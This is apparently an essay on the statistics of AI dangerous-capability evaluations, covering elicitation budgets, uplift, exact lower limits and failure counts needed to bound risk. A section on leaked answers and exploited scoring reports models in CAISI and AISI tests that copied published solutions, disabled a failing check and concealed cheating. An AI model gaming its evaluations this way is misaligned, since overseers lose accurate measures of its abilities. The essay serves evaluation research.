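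Counting program length rules out enormous tables of answers, but not a moderately large table that is extremely hard to compute. Bernstein and Lange found similar attacks on AES and on two widely used public-key systems. "Users have nothing to worry about," they write, because no real attacker gets the tables without computing them. They think the definition is at fault, and that cryptographers' usual conjectures about AES are false when taken literally. The problem affects the cipher(mq, t′) term in the CBC-MAC bound, among other quantities.

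They also reject the defence that ignoring the resources that precomputation requires is merely cautious. A user with a limited budget who protects against an unrealistic attack has less left to protect against realistic ones. They work through an example in which a user of the DSA signature scheme would lose several bits of real security this way.

They recommend two of the repairs they consider. One is to measure the resources an attack uses as the area of the chip it needs multiplied by the time it takes, which penalizes large tables. The other is to count an attack only if a small program can produce it with limited resources. Both limits are necessary because a large program could contain a copy of the attack, and a small program with unlimited resources could generate any of these tables from scratch.

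Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, whose criticism of a security proof had prompted Bernstein and Lange's work, reached a similar view of adversaries that come with free advice, which theorists call *non-uniform*. They argue in *Another look at non-uniformity* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013) that such adversaries are unnatural and undesirable in practical security proofs, and they develop the argument in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019). They point out that a security proof has the form "if this problem is hard, then this scheme is secure". Free advice strengthens the conclusion, and many cryptographers accept it because they think a scheme secure against stronger adversaries must be better. But it also strengthens the assumption, because the problem must now be hard for adversaries with free advice too. Nobody has tested that assumption, since real cryptanalysts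 don't have such advice.

Koblitz and Menezes's main example is Bellare's 2006 proof for NMAC, a method of authenticating messages with a hash function. Bellare concluded that NMAC with the hash function MD5 was secure up to about 2^44 queries for messages of up to 2^20 blocks. His proof allowed free advice, because it relied on a pair of messages that exists but that nobody could feasibly find. However, he judged the strength of the hash function by attacks without free advice. When Koblitz and Menezes allowed it in both places, the guarantee fell to at most 2^22 queries. Bellare replied that a concrete framework of this kind is "inherently non-uniform", and that he had expected his readers to know this.

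AI evaluations should therefore include the effort of finding a strategy in the budget. The 85% result with the guide is then a lower bound on capability at a budget of B₂ plus 40 hours of a specialist's time, and it does not improve the bound at B₂ alone. The budget should also specify what the search started from, because a specialist who begins with a published solution has a much easier job.

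People can reuse what they find more easily with AI than in the P-256 example. Bernstein and Lange calculate that even if an attacker used the table against 2^40 keys, the attack would still take 2^130 steps per key. A guide that took 40 hours to write works out to less than three minutes of writing time per use after a thousand uses, and once someone posts it online, the next user doesn't have to do any of that work. It therefore makes sense to report the effort of finding a strategy separately from the effort of running it, since only someone starting from scratch has to do the search.

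Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish computing done in advance to improve a hacking agent from computing done during the attack. They give the attacker a total of 8 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the held-out exercises on a single attempt, and with this budget its performance rose by more than 40% in relative terms. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure.

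That method depends on being able to check whether an attempt succeeded and then start again. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can restart the analysis of a file on their own computer, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. The budget therefore includes the number of times a strategy can consult the judge. With unlimited submissions in the puzzle example, a script could try all 10,000 codes without using the clues or the model.

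### Testing the strategy on a weaker model

A strategy that already contains most of the solution should also work with a weaker model. Suppose the weaker model in the example reaches 80% with the specialist's guide, up from 15% without it. The guide evidently supplies most of the solution, and M's 85% is weak evidence that M is especially capable at these puzzles. If the weaker model stayed at 15% with the guide, M's score would have to depend on some ability that the weaker model lacks.

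This comparison is a useful check for hidden answers, but the difference between the two scores doesn't bound what M adds. A weaker model might fail because it can't operate the tool, but do much better with a strategy designed for it. As another precaution, Wei and colleagues barred the attacker from using stronger models or outside knowledge, because such help would make it harder to tell how much the model itself contributed.

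### Uplift needs an upper bound on the baseline

*Uplift* is the gain from having the model. Let base(B) be the supremum of success rates over all strategies within B that never use M. Then

uplift(M, B) = cap(M, B) − base(B).

Uplift is never negative, because a person who has the model can always ignore it.

To certify uplift from below, an evaluator needs a lower bound on cap(M, B), which a successful strategy supplies, and an *upper* bound on base(B). The upper bound is difficult to get because the baseline is a supremum over everything that people could do without the model, and a control experiment tests only one such thing. In the example, M with a prompt and tool solves 55% of the pages and the script solves 10%. These results don't establish that M adds 45 percentage points, because the measured 10% is only a lower bound on the baseline, and the difference between two lower bounds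 does not bound the uplift. If someone could write a better script that solves 50% within the same budget, the uplift might be only 5 points.

Cryptographers don't face this problem, because they can calculate the baseline exactly when the secret is random and nothing else the adversary has carries any information about it. The baseline is one half in the left-or-right encryption game, and 1/2^l for a blind guess at an l-bit tag. With the four-digit codes, anyone can read the clues, so the baseline is not the 0.01% success rate of a blind guess, even for a budget of one reply. The same problem arises in hacking and biology, where textbooks, manuals and the target software are available without the model.

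A control group that succeeds often without the model puts a firm upper limit on uplift. The helper with the tool solves 87% of the pages without M, and no success rate can exceed 100%, so the uplift on budget B₃ is at most 13 points, whatever strategy anyone later devises for M. A weak control group, however, cannot establish a lower limit.

Unlike the capability function, uplift can also shrink as the budget grows, because somebody with enough time and skilled help may succeed without the model. If 10% were the best anyone could do on B₂ without M, the uplift would be at least 45 points on B₂ and at most 13 on B₃. A certified uplift therefore holds only for the budget at which the evaluator established it.

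The same difficulty affects a measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose for how much information a model contains about a task. The measure is the length of the shortest program that succeeds without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that succeeds with it. Any successful program that uses the model gives an upper limit on the second length. Showing that the model contains at least a certain amount of information would also require a lower limit on the first length, which means proving that no shorter program succeeds without the model.

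Evaluators can still make a narrower claim about specified procedures. A randomised trial that gives the model to half of its participants can estimate how much it helped those people, given their training and the time they had. That estimate may be what a decision requires if the participants resemble the people of concern. But it compares only two specified strategies, and a better-organised control group might have done as well without the model.

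Both sides of the comparison should follow the same rules, as Koblitz and Menezes argue about free advice. If a specialist spends 40 hours preparing prompts for the model, the baseline should include what the same specialist could do in 40 hours without it, such as writing a better script. The evaluator also has to say whether people in the baseline can use other AI models. If they can, the uplift from M may fall when a competitor releases a similar model, even though cap(M, B) hasn't changed.

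### What a success after training certifies

Suppose M solves 20% of the clue pages with a prompt alone, and 60% after eight hours of fine-tuning on one chip. Then 60% is a lower bound on cap(M, B) for a budget that includes the training. For the model as the company serves it, with no training allowed, the lower bound is still 20%. A lower bound found without training also holds for budgets that add training, because cap(M, B) never decreases as B grows.

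Mahran expresses this difference by treating a prompt or a tool's reply as an input to the same model, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model. The 60% is then a result about the new model. The two descriptions agree as long as anyone who applies the result to the original model mentions the training. Fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompting does not. Mahran cites work by Hofstätter and colleagues on a model altered to suppress certain abilities, where prompting was enough to recover performance on multiple-choice questions but only fine-tuning recovered it on a code-generation task.

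The relevant budget depends on what access people will have. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it, which users of an ordinary chatbot usually can't do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends testing elicitation before release when the developer will have no control afterwards, as with published weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that counts fine-tuning as elicitation and ties the resources for it to what the people in its threat scenarios would have. The review gives the policy 75% on this point and suggests that it specify details such as the computing power used for fine-tuning.

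A large enough training budget makes the capability function useless as a description of M. Once the budget is enough to train an equally good model from scratch, the evaluator can do so without using M, and cap(M, B) is high for every M. Even a small budget may be enough to fine-tune another freely available model on the same examples. When an evaluator claims uplift after training, the baseline must therefore include other models trained with the same data and budget.

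This raises the question of whether training *reveals* an ability that the model already had or *teaches* it a new one. Before training, the two cases can look identical, with the same failures on the same test. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training data. Their method goes through the training examples in order:

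1. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss, −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. This is the number of bits needed to communicate the answer to someone who has an identical copy of the model.
2. Train the model on that example and move on to the next one. Add up the losses over all n examples.
3. When training is complete, measure the average loss on new examples and multiply it by n. Subtract this from the total.

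The *excess description length* is the number of bits that the model took from the examples and can now apply to new ones. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the model begins by guessing, at a loss of 1 bit per question. In one case, its loss drops to 0.1 bits after ten questions and stays there. The total loss is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits. Subtracting the 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits it would have lost at the final rate throughout leaves an excess of 9 bits. In the other case, the loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 over all 1,000 questions, so the total is about 550 bits and the excess about 450. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the smaller excess suggests that training revealed an ability the model already had, rather than teaching it a new one as in the second case.

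The number depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. Some of the early improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. Donoway and colleagues also show that what a model learns about rare inputs contributes little to the total, so the number could be low even if training taught the model a dangerous skill that the test seldom calls for.

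A small amount of information also doesn't guarantee that the ability was already there. The 151 kilobytes that Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed is tiny compared with a model's weights, but it can hold about 25,000 words of plain English, which would be ample room for detailed instructions on a narrow task.

The source of the training data can be more informative than its size. Wei and colleagues trained their model on 33 solutions it had produced itself, and left out the usual step of giving it hints for the exercises it had failed. Because nobody showed the model how to solve the exercises, its improvement on the held-out ones is good evidence that training made existing skills more reliable.

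## From observed successes to a certified lower bound

The true success rate of any strategy within the budget is a lower bound on the capability function, but evaluators observe only how many of their attempts succeed. One success, correctly judged, proves that the true rate is above zero. To certify that it is at least 5% or 50%, evaluators have to repeat the attempt and account for chance.

A single success can prove that a capability exists and also be evidence that the capability is rare. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful output, 1% and 0.5%, in a test of 520 prompts. Exactly one harmful output is nearly seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

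### The exact binomial limit

Suppose an evaluator fixes a strategy, draws n tasks independently from the task distribution D, runs the strategy once on each, and counts k successes. If the true rate is p, the chance of k or more successes is

Pr[Bin(n, p) ≥ k] = the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j) for j = k, …, n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. This chance rises with p. The certified lower bound L is the value of p at which it equals α, the risk of error that the evaluator accepts:

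Pr[Bin(n, L) ≥ k] = α.

If the true rate were below L, the probability of k or more successes in n trials would be less than α. L is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit. When k is zero, L is zero. Otherwise, any statistics package can compute L as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, the form that *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses.

If a strategy succeeds in 3 of 20 trials and α = 0.05, the lower bound L is about 0.042. At a true success rate of 0.042, the probabilities of zero, one and two successes are about 0.42, 0.37 and 0.16. These add up to 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for three or more. The evaluator can therefore certify a success rate of only about 4.2%, although the observed rate was 15%.

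| Result | Observed rate | Certified with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.26% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 4.2% |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | 11% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 8.7% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |

If the attempts were independent, Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on AISI's simulated corporate network would therefore certify a success rate of at least 8.7% on that network.

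The 95% describes the method rather than any single result. An evaluator who uses the method many times will report a limit above the true rate in at most 5% of cases. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves this for every n and every true rate. The actual error rate is usually somewhat below 5% because the number of successes is always whole. The more familiar method, which subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the observed rate, has no such guarantee. With 20 successes in 20 trials, the standard error is zero, so that method would give a lower limit of 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

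The count must include every planned trial. If 8 of the 20 runs crashed and the evaluator left them out, the lower bound would be calculated from 3 successes in 12 runs and rise from 4.2% to 7.2%. That higher bound would be wrong if the model tends to crash on tasks it can't do. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) scores crashed runs as failures, which is the safe choice for a lower bound. The formula also assumes independent trials with a constant success rate, which may not hold if the model's behaviour changes during the test.

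### Picking the best of many strategies

Elicitation usually means trying many strategies and reporting the best. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 strategies on 20 tasks each, and every strategy has a true success rate of 5%. Any one strategy has a 7.5% chance of succeeding on 3 or more tasks, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0755)^50, or about 98%. The evaluator will therefore almost certainly report a success rate of at least 15%, three times the true rate.

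The exact limit gives some protection, since 3 successes in 20 certify a rate of only 4.2%, which is still below the true rate in this example. But 4 in 20 would certify 7.1%, which is above it. A single strategy has only a 1.6% chance of scoring 4 or more, but the best of 50 has a 55% chance.

This is the *winner's curse*, and it affects public rankings of AI models too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that luck inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair with 500 tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 times by less than 0.9 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found the same effect when a model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the one with the highest score. The inflation was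 about as large as expected from sampling noise.

The simplest fix is to choose a strategy, freeze it, and run it on fresh tasks. The evaluator can then search for a strategy in any way and for any length of time, because the certificate doesn't use scores from the search. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, similarly freeze a shortlist of candidate prompts and programs after the search and score them on separate items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, likewise require auditors of document searches to fix both the search method and the audit rule before looking at any of the labels used for certification.

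If fresh tasks are scarce, the evaluator can divide α by the number of strategies. With 50 strategies and α = 0.05, each limit has an error probability of 0.001, and the chance that any of the 50 is too high is at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. This works even if all the strategies ran on the same tasks. However, it lowers the certified bounds, so 3 successes in 20 now certify only 1.0%, and 4 in 20 certify 2.3%. The divisor must count every strategy the evaluator might have reported, including those they abandoned. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use this correction in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* for prompts that tell a model which requests to block. They generate a fixed pool of prompts from one set of examples and compute the exact limits on another.

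Dividing by 50 is not enough if the evaluator wrote the later prompts after seeing how the earlier ones scored on the same tasks. Different scores would have led to different prompts, so the number of strategies the evaluator might have reported is much larger than 50. Jawad and colleagues' second method handles this case by restricting the information the search receives about the protected examples and requiring the search to stop when it has used up its allowance. The evaluator can also avoid the problem by using fresh tasks.

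The evaluator can also use all 1,000 trials without choosing a best strategy. Picking one of the 50 strategies at random for each task is itself a strategy, and its success rate is the average of the 50. The capability function can't be lower than that average. If the evaluator ran the trials this way and saw 50 successes in 1,000, they could certify 3.9% with no correction, compared with 1.0% for a best strategy that scored 3 of 20. This works well when the strategies are about equally good. If one is much better than the rest, the evaluator will certify more by testing it on fresh tasks.

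### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator might run a strategy until it succeeds once, then stop and report one success divided by the number of attempts. This estimate is much too high on average. If the true rate is 5%, it averages about 16%, because a lucky success on the first or second attempt gives an estimate of 100% or 50%.

The exact limit is still valid if the evaluator decided in advance to stop at the first success. The first success comes within n trials exactly when those trials contain at least one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A first success on the twentieth trial therefore certifies the same lower bound, 0.26%, as one success in 20 planned trials. The same reasoning applies to stopping at the third success, or at any other number of successes fixed in advance.

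The limit fails when the evaluator keeps recalculating it and stops as soon as it is high enough. Each recalculation is another chance to issue a false certificate by luck, and with no cap on the number of trials, a false certificate is eventually certain. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured this effect in simulated rankings of six equally good models. When the data were checked 200 times, methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made mistakes in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for a test designed for repeated checks.

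Such tests rely on a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. One way to build it is to divide α among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives look number j an error of

α_j = 6α / (π²j²),

and the total never exceeds α, however many looks there are. Suppose the evaluator checks the exact limit after every 20 trials. The first look has an error of about 0.030, so 3 of 20 certifies 3.5% instead of 4.2%. This is a small price for being able to continue. If the evaluator looks after every single trial, the twentieth look has an error of only 0.000076, and the same result certifies 0.4%. It is therefore better to plan a few widely spaced looks.

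The choice of limit also affects what can be certified. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* combines this schedule with a simpler margin that depends only on the number of trials. After 20 trials, that margin is 50 percentage points, so a strategy with a 15% success rate would get no certificate.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far k has been the number of real successes, but evaluators count the attempts that the judge accepts. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts an attempt that really failed, and let s be the probability that it accepts a real success. The rate at which it accepts attempts is then

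a = s × p + f × (1 − p).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to show that a faulty judge inflates low scores and deflates high ones. With f = 0.3 and s = 0.9, such a judge overstates every true rate below 75%, and a model that always fails scores 30%. Dangerous-capability evaluations often concern rates near zero, where false positives inflate the measured rate most.

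Since s cannot exceed 1, a is at most p + f(1 − p). Rearranging this and replacing a with q, a lower limit on the acceptance rate, gives

p ≥ (q − f) / (1 − f).

A lower bound needs no estimate of s, because successes that the judge misses only make the bound more conservative. It does need an upper limit on f, since the right-hand side falls as f rises. If f is 2%, a result of 3 in 20 certifies a success rate of at least 2.3%, compared with 4.2% if f were zero. If f could be 5%, the same result certifies nothing.

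To bound f, evaluators can give the judge attempts that experts have already identified as failures. If it accepts none of 100, f is at most 3.6% with 97.5% confidence. The evaluators also calculate q with 97.5% confidence, so the chance that either figure is wrong is at most 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, likewise estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and adjust the pass mark to account for the uncertainty. In their experiments, every practical method did noticeably worse than one given the judge's exact error rates.

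A small calibration set can leave the corrected estimate too uncertain to be useful. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 human-checked examples for each of two conditions, the corrected difference between them could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. The known failures also have to resemble the failures this strategy produces. An evaluator who searched hundreds of prompts for a high score may have found one that produces failures the judge wrongly accepts as successes, so estimating f from an ordinary prompt's failures would give too low a value. When there are only a few successes, having an expert check each one is often easiest.

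### Leaked answers and exploited scoring

A judge can apply its rule correctly and still accept an attempt that doesn't show the capability. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds of these cases from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that gives away the answer. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. The model finds these shortcuts itself during the test, unlike an answer that the evaluator put into the strategy.

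The cases of cheating CAISI published in late 2025 include models that found published solutions to hacking challenges online, and models that looked up other programmers' fixes for bugs the models were supposed to fix. One model disabled a failing check instead of repairing the code. Several overloaded a server instead of exploiting the particular flaw the task specified. CAISI used an AI reviewer to search its records, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. On two public benchmarks, each kind of cheating produced successes in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, the figure was 4.8%.

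CAISI describes these figures as lower bounds, since its reviewer may have missed cases. A false-positive rate of 4.8% is already higher than the 4.2% success rate that 3 successes in 20 can certify, so that result would certify nothing until someone had checked the successes.

The way evaluators score these runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026) estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does. It was 71 hours when METR discarded them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It was more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

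METR usually keeps a run that succeeded through a loophole in n but doesn't count it toward k, which is the right practice for a lower bound. If one of 3 successes in 20 runs rested on a leaked answer, the certified rate falls from 4.2% to 1.8%. The model might have solved that task without the leak, so the lower rate may understate its ability, but it won't overstate it. An evaluator who wants the higher number can close the loophole and run fresh trials.

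A forbidden shortcut may still be dangerous. For example, a model might take a server offline by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended flaw. This is evidence of a different capability, and certifying that capability requires a new set of trials and a judge whose rule describes it.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. The affected runs are hard to find because the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. To its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results, but a reviewer can miss a case, and any missed cases count toward f.

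### Many attempts at the same task

Somebody who wants to break into a system can try more than once. If a strategy succeeds on one particular task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in B attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^B.

The probability of at least one success in B attempts rises with p, so a certified lower bound on p gives a certified lower bound on that probability. On one task, a success rate of 4.2% per attempt gives a 35% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 88% chance in 50. The budget must allow B attempts, and the attacker needs some way to tell which one worked.

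The formula 1 − (1 − p)^B overstates the success rate with B attempts when B is at least 2 and p is an average over tasks with different success rates. Suppose a model solves a tenth of the tasks half the time and the rest never, so its average rate is 5%. With 50 attempts at each task, the formula predicts that it will solve 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, of them. It will actually solve about 10%, because extra attempts don't help with tasks it can't solve. The formula overstates the result because it is concave in p, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as p increases. The average rate alone guarantees only that the success rate with B attempts is no lower than that average.

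Repeated attempts also don't replace additional tasks. Suppose an evaluator makes 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the model always solves 3 of them and never solves the others. The evaluator drew only 20 tasks, so the lower bound should be calculated from 3 successes in 20, which gives 4.2%. Treating the attempts as 30 successes in 200 trials would wrongly raise it to 11%.

A common statistic called *pass@k* handles unequal tasks correctly within the attempts that the evaluator made. If a task had c successes in n attempts, the chance that a random selection of B of them includes at least one success is

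1 − C(n − c, B) / C(n, B),

and the evaluator averages this over the tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased if the attempts are independent and come from a fixed policy. It works only for B up to n.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that changing the formula generally cannot remove this restriction. With n attempts per task, even an unlimited supply of tasks generally cannot determine the success rate for more than n attempts, because two populations of tasks can produce the same results at n and different ones beyond it. They took four sets of published results with 10,000 attempts at each problem and asked what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem could have concluded about the failure rate at 1,000. The highest possible failure rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the most favourable case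 and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the least favourable. Anyone who extrapolates beyond n attempts is relying on an assumed distribution of task difficulty.

A lower bound doesn't need that assumption. The evaluator can define one trial as B attempts at a freshly drawn task, count the trial as a success if any attempt works, and apply the exact limit to the number of tasks solved. The resulting bound also holds for any larger number of attempts per task.

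Tasks with several steps raise a further difficulty, because the value of another attempt depends on how much progress a failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, model a task as a chain of steps and compare an agent that keeps its progress after a failure with one that starts again. Suppose there are four steps, each with a 10% chance of success, and the agent can make 100 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in 100 attempts and finishes with a probability of about 99%. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and their bound puts the probability below 1%. Success rates for separate steps therefore don't determine the rate for the whole task. Running the whole task from start to finish avoids having to model how the steps combine.

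### The full procedure

The following steps combine these repairs. The numbers are an invented example with α = 0.05.

1. Write down the model version, the task distribution, the judge's rule and the elicitation budget, including the effort allowed for finding a strategy. Divide α between the sources of error: here, 0.025 for the trials and 0.025 for the judge.
2. Search for strategies on development tasks. The evaluator tries 50.
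3. Freeze the best one, including its prompts, tools and number of attempts. If it makes several attempts at a task, all of them together count as one trial.
4. Fix the number of trials and the times at which to look at the results. The evaluator chooses 200 trials and a single look at the end. Several looks, or several finalists on the same tasks, would require dividing the 0.025 further.
5. Draw 200 fresh tasks and run the strategy on each. Keep every run in the count, and score crashes as failures.
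6. Review every accepted run for leaked answers and exploited scoring, and count affected runs as failures. The judge accepts 64 runs and the reviewers reject 4 of them, which leaves 60.
7. Compute the exact lower limit for the accepted runs. For 60 of 200 with an error of 0.025, q is 23.7%.
8. Bound the false-positive rate of the judge and the reviewers together. Experts supply 100 runs of the frozen strategy that they know to be failures, without telling the reviewers. None gets through, so f is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or 3.6%.
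9. Correct for the judge: (0.237 − 0.036) / (1 − 0.036) = 0.21. If this comes out at zero or below, the test certifies nothing.
10. Report that cap(M, B) is at least 21% on this task distribution, with 95% confidence. Publish the raw counts and the number of strategies tried, and give the baseline separately, because the 21% includes whatever people could have done without the model.

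## Where an upper bound could come from

Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts give both a lower and an upper limit on the success rate of the strategy tested. If the attempts were independent, a strategy with a true rate above 61% would succeed three times or fewer in under 5% of such tests. But an upper bound on the capability function must hold for every strategy within the budget, and more trials of the same strategy can't establish that.

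### What a run of failures rules out

Many dangerous-capability tests end with no successes at all. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α, the accepted risk of error, gives the upper limit

1 − α^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3. Ten failures rule out rates above 26%, and 100 failures rule out rates above 3%. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 299 failures to exclude a rate of 1%, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. Of the eight public test suites in Kaur's review, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100.

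Kaur also measures how far a clean run should change someone's mind. Compare a worrying rate p with an acceptable rate half as high. A run of n failures multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

If the worrying success rate, p, is 1%, 138 failures in a row halve the odds that the model is dangerous, and 458 cut them to a tenth. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator then needs to see enough failures to cut the odds to 1 in 100, which takes 915 trials without a success if p is 1% and 92,097 if p is 0.01%.

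For very small p, a run of failures is likely under both rates, so observing one barely helps tell them apart. If evaluators can conduct at most 100,000 trials, no run of failures can even halve the odds when p is below about 1 in 72,000. Such a rate may still matter, because at 1 in 100,000, a billion requests would produce about 10,000 harmful outputs.

Kaur's limit applies to a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials, but trials are not independent when their prompts are written from a few templates. If 520 prompts come in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

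Evaluators learn more from trials that better separate dangerous models from acceptable ones than from additional prompts. Suppose a skilled tester's campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Getting the same reduction from individual prompts would take about 4,400 clean prompts if the worrying rate per prompt were 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the tester chooses each prompt after seeing the previous replies. Evaluators have to measure the 90% success rate on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate measured on them.

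Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a hypothesis test against a threshold rate. They report that several widely cited evaluations ran too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims. They also offer a sequential test, which stops once the evidence is decisive. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees.

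A sequential test can't reduce the minimum of 299 failures. A model with a true rate of 1% fails 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time, so certifying "below 1%" at that point would be wrong too often. A sequential test can save trials when the evaluator wants to tolerate an occasional success. To exclude a rate of 1%, a fixed test needs 473 trials if it allows one success and 628 if it allows two. A sequential test can stop sooner if the early trials are all failures. Testing for several capabilities requires more trials. If a total error of 5% is split equally among ten capabilities, each one needs 528 failures.

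### From failed steps to a whole campaign

Even if the upper limit on the success rate of one attempt is low, the limit over many attempts can be high. After n attempts that all fail, the chance of at least one success in B further attempts could be as high as 1 − α^(B/n). With α = 0.05 and 520 failures, that limit is 99.7% for an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts. To keep it below 1%, evaluators need about 298 failures for every attempt the attacker can make.

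For tasks with several steps, evaluators can do better by testing each step, or milestone, separately. They start the agent at each milestone from a prepared state and count how often it gets past. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated what evaluators can certify about a campaign of B attempts at individual milestones when the agent has failed every test.

Suppose there are k milestones with success probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₖ. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the k successes in a row that it needs can end in B − k + 1 places, so

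Pr[the agent finishes] ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. The first factor is then C(B, k), the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B.

They applied the theory to results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. On one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. At 97.5% confidence, the record of 40 failures leaves open a success rate of 8.8% at each of the four, and no other combination that it leaves open has a higher product. That product is about 6 in 100,000. The chance of finishing the task therefore stays below 1% for:

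- 169 attempts if every failure erases all progress, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation that takes account of the attempts used up in failed runs;
- 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove that no valid method can require many fewer failures. Their argument generalises the one behind the figure of 299. Every agent too risky to certify must have a probability of at most α of failing every trial. This sets a minimum number of failures, and they give a way of dividing the trials among the milestones that exceeds this minimum by fewer than k failures.

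The upper and lower bounds therefore meet, as they nearly do for double encryption. When B is large and the permitted risk ε is small, the number of failures required is approximately

- ln(1/α) × (B/ε)^(1/k) if every failure erases all progress;
- ln(1/α) × B / (k! × ε)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress.

With four milestones, evaluators need ten times as many failures under the first rule for a campaign 10,000 times as long, and 10,000 times as many under the second. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts, they would need about 1,200 failures under the first rule or about 16 million under the second.

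These are bounds on the number of failed trials an evaluator must collect, not on the greatest success any strategy could achieve. The certificate also assumes that the agent never does better in deployment than it did from the prepared states, and the test does not check this. It further assumes that the milestones are the only route. If the second milestone is exploiting a flaw in a server, the certificate does not cover a strategy that finds the administrator's password in an old email.

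### Why queries cannot cover every prompt

Testing randomly sampled prompts can bound the average success rate from above, but not the capability function, which is a supremum over all strategies. If 299 randomly chosen prompts all fail, then with 95% confidence the average success rate over the distribution they were drawn from is below 1%. A single prompt that always works would still raise the capability function to 1.

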